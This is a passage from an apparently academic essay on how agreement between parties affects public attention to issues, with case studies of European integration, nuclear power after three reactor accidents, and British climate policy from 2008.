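In 2004 Cees van der Eijk and Mark Franklin described the same quiet about Europe as a "sleeping giant". *Sleeping Giant* (Catherine de Vries, 2007) sets out their argument. First, most voters had real opinions about Europe. Few skipped the survey questions and many took strong positions, which would be unlikely if they were answering at random. Second, voters disagreed about Europe as much as they disagreed about left and right, while in most countries the parties disagreed about Europe far less. A politician who offered voters a choice on Europe could therefore win votes from both left and right.

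Christoffer Green-Pedersen replied in *A Giant Fast Asleep* that researchers had concentrated too much on Eurosceptic parties (those hostile to the EU) on the far left and far right. In his account, Europe becomes an election issue only if mainstream parties have something to gain from it, and usually they don't. They had mostly negotiated the treaties themselves, so a campaign about Europe would have been about their own record. Denmark was his main test because it had Eurosceptic parties on both wings and a history of close referendums, so the rival theory seemed most likely to hold there.

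De Vries tested when opinions about Europe affected votes, using surveys from 11 national elections between 1992 and 2002. She expected an effect only where voters both saw the parties as far apart on Europe and named Europe as an important problem in large enough numbers. To measure how far apart voters saw the parties, she divided the parties' perceived spread on Europe by their perceived spread on the left–right scale. A value of 1 means the parties differed as much over Europe as over left and right. She then estimated how a party's odds of getting a person's vote changed with the distance between their positions on Europe, after allowing for other issues.

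| Elections | Party conflict over Europe, relative to left and right | Change in odds per unit of squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Britain 1992, 1997, 2001 | 1.0, 1.5, 1.9 | −16%, −15%, −13% |
| Denmark 1994, 1998, 2001 | 1.0, 1.4, 1.4 | −14%, −10%, −5% |
| Netherlands 1994, 1998, 2002 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.8 | no significant effect |
| Germany 1998, 2002 | 0.5, 0.5 | no significant effect |

(De Vries prints 2.65 for Britain in 2001, but her own two figures, 1.15 and 0.60, give 1.9.)

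The distances are measured on a five-point scale and squared, so a party two steps away from a voter is three units further away than a party one step away. In Britain in 2001, each unit multiplied the party's odds by 0.87, so three units lowered them by about a third (0.87³ ≈ 0.66). Left-right distance had a much larger effect at the same election, lowering the odds by 43 per cent per unit.

The Dutch election of 2002 is informative because only one of the two conditions changed. Pim Fortuyn's new party helped to double the measured conflict over Europe, yet hardly any voters named Europe as a problem, and the issue had no detectable effect on their choices. Experts who rated the parties thought Europe was unimportant to Fortuyn's party, so it had a different position without campaigning on it. The result therefore need not contradict the prediction that salience rises when a party breaks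 the agreement.

De Vries concluded that Eurosceptic parties at the extremes play a crucial role when they choose to emphasise Europe. Their emphasis correlated with party conflict (0.64) and with salience (0.58), but correlations from so few elections can't show which came first. The British case is also a problem, because her method classified the Conservatives, who had governed for 18 years until 1997, as the extreme Eurosceptic party. They are more usually described as a mainstream party, in which case the British evidence shows a mainstream party taking up the issue, as Green-Pedersen thought necessary.

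The two also seem to disagree about Denmark because they measured different things. Opinions about Europe can shift some votes, as de Vries found, even when an election is mostly about something else. Only about 4.5 per cent of Danish voters named Europe as the most important problem in 1994 and 1998, and fewer did in 2001.

### Treaties, referendums and the euro crisis

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the EU and committed most of its members to a single currency. The Danish parliament approved it in May by 130 votes to 25. Three weeks later 50.7 per cent of Danish voters rejected it, and in September only 51 per cent of French voters accepted it. The Danes approved it at a second vote in 1993, after their government had won exemptions. Parties and voters disagreed again in 2005, over a proposed European constitution. In France 55 per cent of voters rejected it. Three days later 61.5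 per cent of Dutch voters did the same, although parties with 128 of the 150 seats in the Dutch lower house supported it.

A referendum gives voters a choice that the parties have not offered, so these results are good evidence that party agreement had concealed disagreement among voters. They are weaker evidence about whether agreement had kept attention low. The agreement was also incomplete in France, where the Gaullists split in 1992 and the Socialists in 2005.

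Hooghe and Marks (2005), in *The Neofunctionalists Were (almost) Right*, counted 28 national referendums on Europe in 17 member and candidate countries. They argued that the permissive consensus had turned into a "constraining dissensus", in which governments negotiating in Brussels have to worry about a hostile public at home. Haas and the other early theorists correctly expected integration to become more controversial and to draw in more people, but they wrongly expected the controversy to produce more integration.

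*Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century* (Hooghe and Marks, 2019) describes the change in three steps. Countries that depend on each other come under pressure to make decisions jointly. Those decisions either stay among ministers, officials and interest groups or enter mass politics, depending on the stakes and on whether anyone can politicise them. If they enter mass politics, national identity becomes important, and the conflict strengthens radical parties and weakens established ones.

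During the euro crisis, which began in 2010 when Greece could no longer borrow at affordable rates, governments tried to stop this process at the second step. Hooghe and Marks write that a common budget was not politically feasible, so governments mainly treated the crisis as a regulatory matter for unelected bodies such as the European Central Bank. The bank gained powers over commercial banks, and its bond-buying helped to preserve the euro, but nationalist parties kept gaining support. By the Sheffield test, this was attempted depoliticisation, because public opposition did not decline when governments delegated these decisions.

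Hodson and Puetter (2019) object that the dissensus has not constrained integration very much. They argue that integration has intensified since Maastricht because mainstream governing parties found ways round the opposition. This is a fair objection to the word "constraining", but it does not weaken the evidence of greater conflict. In *Awakening the Sleeping Giant*, Kostelka and Krejcova (2025) note that turnout at European Parliament elections has risen since 2014 after falling for decades, and link the rise to politicisation and to Eurosceptic parties.

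Edgar Grande, Swen Hutter and Hanspeter Kriesi have made the most thorough attempt to measure that conflict. Kriesi quotes the definition that Grande and Hutter use, "an expansion of the scope of conflict within the political system", which is close to Schattschneider's idea of a fight that draws a crowd. In *Is the giant still asleep* (2016), Grande and Hutter apply it to national election campaigns, where they would expect political conflict to be most intense. The method is to break newspaper reports into short statements that link a politician or party to an issue. Researchers then work out what share of the statements concerns Europe (*S*), how wide a range of actors makes them (*A*), and how far apart their positions are (*P*). The index of politicisation is:

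*S* × (*A* + *P*)

Suppose that 10 per cent of the statements in one campaign are about Europe, but they come from a few leaders who nearly agree, so *A* and *P* are both 0.1. That campaign scores 2. If only 5 per cent of the statements in another campaign are about Europe, but *A* and *P* are both 0.4, it scores 4. A campaign can therefore score low even when Europe is discussed often, if few leaders discuss it and they largely agree.

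The team studied West European countries from the 1970s onwards and found bursts of politicisation around membership and major treaties rather than a steady rise. Radical right parties led some of these bursts, and mainstream parties led others. But the index uses newspaper coverage, so it measures media attention rather than voters' attention.

### Attention in Britain before and after the referendum

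Britain has an unusually long record of which issues voters consider important. Each month Ipsos asks roughly 1,000 adults, in an open question, to name the most important issue and any others. Ipsos' *Issues Index June 2026* (2026) gives the highest and lowest readings for Europe, and Full Fact's *Europe not the biggest issue, say polls* (2014) gives readings for 1997 and 2014. The 2016 figures come from Ipsos' February report (2016) and its *Concern about the EU reaches second-highest recorded level* (2016). Later figures come from Ipsos MORI's *Issues Index June 2017* (2017), *Issues Index June 2019* (2019) and *Issues Index* (2020).

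| Date | Share naming Europe | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, highest poll | 43% | Conservatives arguing over the single currency |
| August 2010 | 1% | Three months after the first Greek rescue |
| Early 2014 | 6% | A year after David Cameron promised a referendum |
| February 2016 | 20% | Cameron announces the date |
| June 2016 | 32% | Month of the vote |
| July 2016 | 40% | After the vote to leave |
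| June 2017 | 41% | Negotiations about to begin |
| April 2019 | 72% | Parliament deadlocked over the terms |
| June 2019 | 65% | Conservatives choosing a new leader |
| June 2020 | 32% | Britain has left; trade talks continue |
| August 2024 | 2% | After a general election |

The format of the question matters here too. Full Fact's *Europe is more important, now you mention it* (2014) compared the 6 per cent in early 2014 with the 17 per cent who chose Europe from a list in another poll.

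Europe was a prominent issue in 1997 even though both main parties had promised a referendum before joining the single currency. The division was partly cross-cutting, because the Conservatives were fighting among themselves, but like the American Democrats' split over civil rights, it did not keep the issue out of public attention. In 2001 the Conservatives campaigned to "save the pound" and lost heavily. They also lost their small advantage on the issue. In Ipsos' *Best Party On Key Issues*, the share naming them best on Europe fell from 28 per cent in July 2000 to 18 per cent in September 2007, when Labour had 21 per cent. Cameron, their leader from 2005, told the party to stop "banging on about Europe".

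A party with no lead on an issue stopped raising it, and four years later almost nobody named it as a concern. This fits the four steps, but there were other causes too. Labour had put off joining the euro in 2003, which removed the decision people had been arguing about, and the banking crisis dominated the polls from 2008.

### Crises or challenger parties

The return of conflict over Europe is commonly explained either by crises, which showed people what they could lose through the EU, or by the rise of new parties. Catherine de Vries and Sara Hobolt make the second case in *Political Entrepreneurs* (2020), which compares established parties to dominant firms that keep certain products off the market. Challenger parties, which have not held government office, act as issue entrepreneurs. They pick an issue that divides the established parties internally and take a position that none of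 those parties offers. They have no coalition partners to upset and no record in office to defend.

The order of events in the 1990s favours the first explanation. No new party was behind the Danish vote of June 1992. The UK Independence Party (UKIP) dates from 1993 and the Danish People's Party from 1995, both after Maastricht. In Germany, Alternative für Deutschland appeared in 2013 in protest at the euro rescues, but strains among the mainstream parties did not depend on it. Freudlsperger and Weinrich, in *Promoting the regulatory or the redistributive state*, analysed Bundestag debates since 1978 and found that the parties' general agreement on Europe broke down as integration moved into costly areas close to the state's core powers.

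A crisis was not enough by itself to end party agreement, however. Portugal and Spain suffered badly after 2010, but no large party in either country campaigned to leave the euro or the EU. In June 2011, a month after Portugal accepted a rescue loan with harsh conditions, the three parties that had backed the loan won 78 per cent of the vote. Greece had a similar crisis, but there Syriza, a radical left party that opposed the terms of the Greek loans, rose from 5 per cent of the vote in 2009 to 36 per cent in January 2015. Kriesi combines the two accounts, arguing that each region of Europe already had its own underlying conflicts and that the crises brought them out in different ways.

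Challengers often failed as well. Geert Wilders centred his 2012 Dutch election campaign on leaving the EU, during the euro crisis, and his party fell from 24 seats to 15. UKIP came second in Britain at the 2009 European Parliament election, yet 1 per cent of people named Europe to Ipsos the following summer. In 2013 between 16 and 18 per cent of people thought UKIP had the best policy on Europe, but only 6 per cent named the subject a few months later. Raskin and Sadeh (2021) suggest that Eurosceptic parties gain credibility from prominent integration events that signal a loss of national autonomy and fall close to a national election.

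The biggest British increase came when a governing party put the question to a vote. This resembles the American coverage of Nicaragua, which seemed to depend on whether a decision was pending. Cameron was under pressure when he promised a referendum in January 2013. In October 2011, at the height of the euro crisis, 81 Conservative MPs had defied him to demand one, and by the time of his promise UKIP was taking votes from his party. The crisis and UKIP therefore both probably contributed, but by changing what a mainstream party stood to gain. This fits Green-Pedersen's account better than either of the simpler explanations.

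UKIP may have done more to raise public concern about Europe than the Ipsos series shows, because it linked Europe to immigration, which Ipsos counts separately. Concern about immigration reached a record 56 per cent in September 2015. In the month after the referendum, it fell by ten points while concern about Europe rose by eight. Some people may have had the same worry throughout and only described it differently.

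### When the parties stopped arguing

In 2017 Labour and the Conservatives both promised to carry out the referendum result, but 41 per cent of people still named Europe as an important issue. The parties agreed that Britain would leave the EU but disagreed about the terms, and the negotiations brought repeated deadlines. Public attention peaked in April 2019, after Parliament rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times.

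The fall that followed tests the first prediction, that salience drops once parties agree. About half of it came before the parties agreed. The share naming Europe had already dropped from 65 to 32 per cent by June 2020, six months before Labour voted for the Conservative government's trade deal with the EU. The share naming it as the single most important issue fell from 53 to 6 per cent in the same year. Britain had formally left the EU by then, and 72 per cent of people were naming the coronavirus.

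The rest of the fall in public attention fits the four steps better. By the election of July 2024 neither main party proposed rejoining the EU, although YouGov's polls regularly found that more than half of Britons thought leaving had been a mistake. A month later 2 per cent named Europe as an important issue. The four steps would produce this combination of widespread regret and very little attention, but the treaties had also been signed by then, so reporters had no decision left to cover.

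## Nuclear power before and after three accidents

Reactor accidents have exact dates, so their effect on party agreement is easier to isolate than that of Europe's crises, which lasted for years. On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though little radiation escaped. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread across Europe. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down. If a crisis can break an agreement between parties by itself, at least one of these accidents should have done so.

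### The early agreement

From the mid-1950s, governments, major parties and industry in the United States and western Europe all wanted civil nuclear power. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall the American belief in 1955 that it would make electricity "too cheap to meter". West Germany's Social Democrats, then in opposition, adopted a plan in 1956 that presented atomic energy as a route to general prosperity. In France, both Gaullists and Communists supported it. Pierre Messmer's government announced a huge building programme in March 1974, after the first oil shock, without asking Parliament to vote on it.

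Both main parties in Britain continued to support nuclear power after an accident at home. In October 1957, a reactor that made plutonium for weapons caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and the authorities poured away milk from the surrounding farms. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, published only a summary of the inquiry's report.

American magazines of the 1950s ran many articles on nuclear power, most of them favourable, even though officials agreed about it. Baumgartner and Jones call it a "wave of enthusiasm" when an issue spreads this way. This counts against the simple version of step 2, in which news media neglect whatever officials agree about, because a new technology can evidently be news while nobody important disputes it.

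### How the American monopoly came apart

American nuclear policy is Baumgartner and Jones's main example of a policy monopoly. A policy monopoly is a closed community of specialists that controls an issue (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, *Essays on Policy Dynamics*). It depends on an institution responsible for the issue and on an image that the public accepts. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, and a single joint committee of Congress dominated the legislation. The public image of nuclear power was one of economic progress and technical expertise.

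Policy changes slowly while outsiders remain indifferent. If the policy's image turns bad, outsiders feel entitled to intervene, and each intervention attracts more of them. Long quiet periods therefore alternate with short bursts of change, a pattern Baumgartner and Jones call punctuated equilibrium.

Baumgartner and Jones measured the volume of coverage separately from its tone. They counted the articles on nuclear power listed in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines, over most of the twentieth century. They coded each title as positive, negative or neutral by asking whether someone running the industry would have been pleased to see it. They also coded the *New York Times* and the records of congressional hearings, and compared the results with data on regulation and share prices.

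*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) reports that coverage of nuclear power had turned negative by about the end of the 1960s. Congress held more critical hearings, including in committees that had not previously dealt with the subject. These changes were under way well before the Three Mile Island accident.

Some of the first critics worked for the Commission. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* describes how John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, experts at its Livermore laboratory, warned from 1969 that even the radioactivity released in normal operation could cause cancer and genetic damage. In 1971 the Commission retreated and proposed stricter limits. The same year, a federal court ruled that the Commission had to take proper account of environmental damage before licensing a reactor. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) adds two groups of critics from outside the Commission: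 consumer advocates who challenged electricity companies before state regulators, and local politicians who made their careers by opposing nearby plants. In 1974 Congress passed a law splitting the Commission in two, so that the same body would no longer both promote and police reactors, and in 1977 it abolished its own joint committee.

Public opinion was slower to change. The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* cites a poll from just before Three Mile Island in which supporters of more nuclear plants outnumbered opponents by 53 per cent to 29. Opponents became a majority for the first time after the accident. The accident changed many people's minds, but the specialists had lost control of the issue years earlier. The post *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* treats 1979 as a possible guide to how Americans would respond to a harmful but not catastrophic AI failure,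 and advises people who want to influence policy to work on media coverage before one happens. The history supports that advice more than it supports waiting for an accident.

The strongest objection to Baumgartner and Jones is economic. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, while interest rates and building costs rose. American electricity companies ordered no reactors for decades after 1978, and they cancelled every one ordered since 1974. Ifri, a French policy institute, attributes the halt to basic economics as well as politics.

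The effects of criticism and cost are difficult to separate, because the consumer advocates set out to destroy the economic case for nuclear power, and stricter safety rules made reactors more expensive. A later test, *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, links sharp changes in American nuclear budgets to attention from Congress and the president. That supports the theory for government spending but does little to explain why companies stopped ordering reactors. Baumgartner and Jones have good evidence that the criticism came before the accident, but weaker evidence that it caused the orders to stop.

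### Birkland's conditions for a focusing event

The most exact definition of a focusing event comes from the political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997). The event must be sudden and fairly rare. It must do harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the harm must fall on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time, which leaves officials little chance to settle on a story first. Windscale met this last condition poorly because Macmillan controlled much of what people learned about it.

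Birkland calls such an event a "potential" focusing event, because its effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use it. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of these events change which issues dominate a field of policy. Groups then often try to widen the argument or to contain it. Environmental organisations could use an oil spill this way, but hurricanes had no comparable lobby.

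Organised groups are not enough for an accident to produce concrete results either. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over who should pay for cleaning up oil spills. Three Mile Island had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to the intangible harm of the accident and to a field that was already highly polarised. Opponents of nuclear power had groups ready to use the accident, but the industry was organised too.

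Jerry Brown, the Governor of California, made opposition to nuclear power part of his challenge to President Carter for the 1980 Democratic nomination. Inflation and the American hostages in Iran dominated the campaign. Brown won no primaries and withdrew in April.

### West Germany after Chernobyl

The West German agreement had also begun to fail before the accident usually associated with its end. In 1975 winegrowers, farmers and students occupied a planned reactor site at Wyhl, in the south-west, and much larger protests followed elsewhere. The Social Democrats, who led the government until 1982, were split. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt and many trade unionists wanted more reactors, but a growing share of members did not. Voters could see this cross-cutting division, but those who opposed nuclear power had no major party to vote for. The Greens, who became a national party in 1980, acted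 as issue entrepreneurs and entered the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, in 1983 with 5.6 per cent of the vote.

Fallout from Chernobyl reached West Germany within days. Parents kept children out of sandpits, and farmers destroyed vegetables. That August the Social Democrats resolved to end nuclear power within ten years. The accident almost certainly hastened the decision, but the party was already divided over the issue, and a new rival was competing for its voters.

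The Social Democrats lost the election of January 1987 despite the change. Their share of the vote fell slightly, to 37.0 per cent, while the Greens' rose to 8.3 per cent. Helmut Kohl's coalition of the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Free Democrats (FDP) stayed in power. It had created a federal environment ministry weeks after the accident but continued to support nuclear power.

The parties stayed divided for 25 years. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a phase-out with the electricity companies in 2000, and the Bundestag passed it into law in 2001. In October 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of CDU/CSU and FDP extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years, in a Bundestag vote of 308 to 289.

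### The German reversal of 2011

*'Nuclear Power? No, Thank You!'* describes how, on 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, about 60,000 people formed a 45-kilometre human chain from one of Germany's oldest nuclear plants to Stuttgart. Activists had planned the protest before the accident to oppose the extension, so the organised groups that Birkland thought important were already campaigning against a recent decision.

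According to DW, the German international broadcaster, Merkel suspended the extension three days after the disaster began. Before the end of March her party lost control of Baden-Württemberg, the conservative state around Stuttgart, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state. On 30 June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79, with eight abstentions, to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. Most of the votes against came from the Left party, which wanted a faster exit.

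The crisis therefore ended a long disagreement between the German parties and led them to agree on the opposite of the policy they had shared in the 1960s.

Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, tracked public opinion with online surveys taken before and after the accident. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from −5 (shut every plant immediately) to +5 (build more).

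| Supporters of | June–July 2010 | March 2011, after the accident | August–September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | +1.5 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| FDP | +1.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Social Democrats | −2.0 | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| Greens | −3.1 | −3.9 | −3.5 |
| All respondents | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 |

The average for all respondents fell by 1.2 points after the Fukushima accident and had hardly recovered five months later. But it had already fallen by 1.0 point between spring 2009 and summer 2010, so nearly half of the total decline came before the accident. Supporters of the CDU/CSU, the main party in the government that had just extended the reactors' lives, shifted the most, by 2.8 points.

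The accident may not be the only cause. The March figures come only from people who answered on or after 14 March, the day Merkel suspended the extension, and they include just 92 CDU/CSU supporters. Some of these people may have been following Merkel, much as Republicans followed Nixon on price controls in 1971.

Meyer and Schoen then estimated what would have happened if the CDU/CSU had kept its old policy. They modelled its supporters' voting intentions twice, once with the party positions these supporters perceived in 2011 and once with those they had perceived in 2010. With the 2010 positions, between 9 and 14 per cent of these supporters no longer chose the party, an estimated loss of one to two per cent of all voting intentions. The policy change won over few opponents, because only about 12 per cent of opposition supporters found it credible in May 2011, compared with 60 per cent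 of CDU/CSU supporters.

Their explanation of why the reversal worked is close to step 1 of the claim about party agreement. By adopting the opposition's policy, they argue, the government made nuclear power a "non-issue" on which no relevant party could campaign. They did not measure this effect, but the Greens' results are consistent with it. The party polled above 20 per cent nationally in spring 2011 but won only 8.4 per cent at the 2013 election. The euro crisis and an unpopular Green plan to raise taxes probably also contributed to the fall.

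The fall in attention is hard to measure directly because, as Meyer and Schoen point out, election surveys rarely ask about a policy once the parties have made it a non-issue. Party agreement can therefore reduce both public attention and the evidence about it.

### Why Britain and France kept their reactors

Because of Chernobyl, officials restricted the sale of sheep from almost 10,000 British farms, and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012. Labour moved away from nuclear power, though less far than the German Social Democrats did. Its 1987 manifesto promised to gradually reduce Britain's dependence on nuclear energy. The Conservative government approved a new reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk in March 1987 and won the election in June.

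Labour had less reason than the Social Democrats to go further, because it had no Green rival in Parliament and its trade unions were divided. Miners wanted coal, and many power workers wanted reactors. Chernobyl had not stopped the government from planning more reactors after Sizewell. But when ministers tried to sell the electricity industry in 1989, investors would not accept the cost of the nuclear plants, and the government shelved its plans for more reactors.

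By 2011 Labour and the Conservatives both supported building new reactors, partly to cut carbon emissions. The Liberal Democrats had opposed them, but they were now in coalition with the Conservatives and had agreed not to block new plants. Chris Huhne, the Liberal Democrat energy secretary, asked the chief nuclear inspector to review British safety after Fukushima, and the inspector found no reason to curtail nuclear power. In July the Commons approved a policy statement on new reactors by 267 votes to 14. The Greens had one MP, so no party could do what the German opposition had done.

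In Ipsos MORI polls for the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, British support for replacing old reactors fell from 47 per cent in late 2010 to 36 per cent in June 2011, then rose to 50 per cent by December. The association's sponsorship is unlikely to explain these changes, since it commissioned all three polls.

In France the main parties shared responsibility for the reactors. François Mitterrand, a Socialist, had called for a pause in the programme before he became president in 1981, but his government continued most of it. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded, he was sharing power with a Gaullist prime minister, Jacques Chirac. The head of the official radiation service assured the public that the fallout posed no danger. Reactors already supplied well over half of France's electricity. The powerful unions at the state electricity company defended them, and the two-round voting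 system kept the Greens out of the National Assembly until 1997.

Agreement between French parties on nuclear power partly broke down after Fukushima. The Socialists wanted the Greens as allies for the 2012 elections, and in November 2011 the two parties agreed to close 24 of France's 58 reactors by 2025. François Hollande, the Socialist presidential candidate, promised to cut the nuclear share of electricity from 75 to 50 per cent. The deal fits Green-Pedersen's argument that small parties influence large ones mainly as possible partners in government. President Nicolas Sarkozy attacked the plan as a threat to jobs and household bills.

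The argument increased public support for nuclear power. Brouard, Gougou and colleagues (2013), in *A Campaign Effect*, report that support rose from 50 per cent in October 2011 to 58 per cent in December and 66 per cent in May 2012. To check this, they combined 24 readings from six survey series into a monthly index of support, which was fairly stable from March to November 2011 and then rose by 14 points in four months.

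Brouard and colleagues attribute the rise to heavy media coverage, unprecedented conflict between the parties, and the Sarkozy camp's reframing of the debate. The severe economic crisis at the time may have made closing reactors look expensive regardless of what Sarkozy said. Hollande still won the election. According to the trade publication Power Technology, France wrote the 50 per cent target into law in 2015 but has judged it a threat to energy security since 2017.

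### One accident, three party systems

Grossman observes in *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* that the same shocks changed nuclear policy in different ways even in neighbouring countries. Fukushima gives a cleaner comparison than Chernobyl because no dangerous fallout from Japan reached Germany, Britain or France. People in all three countries watched the same explosions on television. The accident therefore cannot by itself explain why only Germany decided to close all its reactors within about a decade. The German news magazine *Der Spiegel* announced the end of the nuclear age within hours of the accident, a prediction that Uekoetter (2012) remarks in *Fukushima and the Lessons of History* was right for Germany.

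The party systems could plausibly explain the difference, but the countries also differed in other ways. France got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors, and Germany less than a quarter. Dependence on nuclear power cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain relied on it even less than Germany did and still planned to build more reactors. Germany also had a stronger protest movement, which had helped to create its party system.

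Comparing Germany's responses to Chernobyl and Fukushima removes some of these differences. The CDU/CSU and the FDP governed during both accidents, and Chernobyl did far more harm to Germans. Yet Kohl kept his nuclear policy after Chernobyl, while Merkel abandoned hers after Fukushima. By 2011 it was risky for her to hold firm, because her own supporters were changing their minds and her party faced a difficult state election within two weeks. It was also fairly easy to retreat, because the Social Democrats and Greens had already written an exit law that she could return to.

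Italy best supports the view that an accident can break an agreement between parties. Its main parties had supported nuclear power before Chernobyl, though the programme was small and local opposition had slowed it. After the accident, the small Radical Party and other campaigners gathered enough signatures to force referendums. In November 1987 large majorities voted to remove some of the legal supports for nuclear power, with the backing of most major parties, and by 1990 Italy had closed its last reactors. Campaigners still needed a legal way to put the question to voters, but they would probably have had much less success without Chernobyl, so the accident mattered more in Italy than in Germany.

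### How long attention lasted

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to a problem usually fades once people realise what they would have to give up to solve it. The third prediction is that attention will fade faster where the parties agree on the response. Germany's experience after 1986 and after 2011 fits this fairly well. Nuclear power remained a campaign issue for the quarter of a century in which the parties disagreed, then lost most of its electoral value within about two years of their agreement. In France, news coverage of nuclear power was exceptionally high in 2011 and 2012, when the parties made it an issue in a presidential campaign.

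This support is weaker than it looks, because the evidence concerns votes, opinions and news coverage, not salience itself. Germany also had events that kept nuclear power in the news whatever the parties said. Trains carrying radioactive waste to a store at Gorleben drew large protests until the last train ran in November 2011.

The German agreement of 2011 did not last either, although there was no new reactor accident to end it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut gas supplies, the government kept the last three reactors running until 15 April 2023. The CDU/CSU and the FDP, which had voted for the exit, now opposed closing them on that date. Alternative für Deutschland had already campaigned against the exit for years. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that month, 59 per cent of Germans thought the closure was wrong and 34 per cent thought it right.

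Critics and defenders of Germany's nuclear exit also disagree about how the country made the decision. WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, argues that the exit committed Germany to at least a decade of higher emissions, more deaths from air pollution and higher household costs. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit* rejects the charge that Germany panicked and describes the exit as the result of fifty years of democratic argument. The foundation is close to the Greens, but the protests at Wyhl and the law of 2001 support its account of the timing. Friedrich Merz, the CDU chancellor since 2025, has called the exit a mistake, but his coalition agreement with the Social Democrats contained no plan to reverse it.

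## Climate policy in Britain, 2008 to 2026

British parties reached agreement on climate policy by competing over who could promise more, whereas German parties agreed to give up nuclear power after fighting over it for decades. The Climate Change Act of 2008 passed the Commons almost unopposed, and in 2019 MPs tightened its main target without a vote. Yet in November 2021 more people named the environment as an important issue than in any month since Ipsos began recording it in 1988. This looks like clear evidence against the claim that agreement between parties lowers public attention. The agreement broke down between 2023 and 2025, so Britain also provides a test of whether attention rises when parties divide.

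### How competition produced the Act

Climate policies tend to raise someone's bills or taxes before they bring any benefit, so for years the main British parties preferred to do little about climate change and not to compete over it. *Explaining Radical Policy Change* (Carter and Jacobs, 2014) calls this a "passive consensus". Public attention was also low, as the four steps predict.

In May 2005 the campaign group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, which demanded a law with binding annual targets for cutting emissions. David Cameron became Conservative leader that December and used the environment to improve his party's image. He endorsed the campaign on 1 September 2006, and by the end of the month 412 of the 646 MPs had signed a motion supporting it. Within six weeks of Cameron's endorsement David Miliband, Labour's environment secretary, announced a bill. He had said privately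 that Labour could not be seen as "the only party not supporting this idea".

The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the government, came out in October 2006. It estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the world economy 5 to 20 per cent of its output each year, while preventing it would cost about 1 per cent. Ministers and business groups could now defend climate policy on economic grounds.

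Carter and Jacobs call the result a "competitive consensus", meaning the parties shared a goal and each tried to look more committed to it than the others. The competition continued after the Act. When the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats opposed a new coal-fired power station at Kingsnorth in Kent, Labour responded in April 2009 by ruling out new coal plants that did not capture at least part of their carbon.

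Everyone Carter and Jacobs interviewed called Cameron's change of position critical. The interviewees were insiders, and Jacobs had been Gordon Brown's adviser on climate policy, so they may have overrated the importance of events at Westminster. But the official record of the final Commons debate (House of Commons, *Commons Journal 264*, 2008) supports their account. On 28 October 2008, both opposition parties tried to make the bill stricter. The Conservatives forced a vote on an emissions limit for power stations and lost by 280 to 202. The Liberal Democrats lost a vote on emissions from international aviation and shipping by 280 to 62.

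The bill then passed by 463 votes to 3. Peter Lilley, who had led the Conservative attack on the Bank of England Bill in 1997, was one of the three who voted against it. Two more opponents, Ann Widdecombe and Philip Davies, did not vote because they were tellers, who count the votes.

Conservative support was probably thinner than that result suggests. The bill had passed its second reading in June by 344 votes to 3, but the Labour MP Colin Challen complained in a motion, UK Parliament's *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]* (2008), that far fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted for it. Their absence shows that a lopsided vote can be a poor measure of how many people in a party are committed to its policy. It doesn't prove that they were hostile, because MPs often miss votes when the result is certain.

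The competition between the parties contradicts step 1, which holds that parties gain nothing by campaigning on an issue they agree about. Cameron gained a new image for his party, and Labour risked losing its own reputation. Even so, voters' priorities changed little. In a 2006 poll, 94 per cent of respondents wanted at least some action to limit climate change, but Carter and Jacobs report that only 5 to 10 per cent named the environment as a major issue between mid-2007 and mid-2010. They conclude that the parties were responding to campaigners and worries about their own image rather than pursuing a large group of voters.

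### An adviser that ministers found hard to refuse

The Act set an emissions target for 2050 and required governments to set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, on the way to it. It also created the Committee on Climate Change, now the Climate Change Committee, to advise on both. AEF, which campaigns on the environmental effects of flying, reported in *Climate Bill to demand that international aviation emissions are 'taken account of'* (2008) that the government accepted the Committee's interim advice in full, raising the required cut in emissions from 60 to 80 per cent before the bill's final Commons vote.

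Parliament gave the Committee much less power than it had given the Bank of England. The Committee only recommends carbon budgets, which ministers propose and Parliament approves. An official told Carter and Jacobs that the Committee was still an effective "official lobby", because ministers felt they could not do less than it recommended. The government accepted the budgets it recommended in 2009, despite misgivings in the Treasury, and again in 2011.

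Peter Burnham's theory that ministers delegate to escape blame fits this arrangement poorly. Ministers still had to answer for high energy bills, and an expert body could now criticise them publicly if they did too little. Delegation also happened at the same time as party agreement, whereas at the Bank it came years earlier.

### Net zero without a vote

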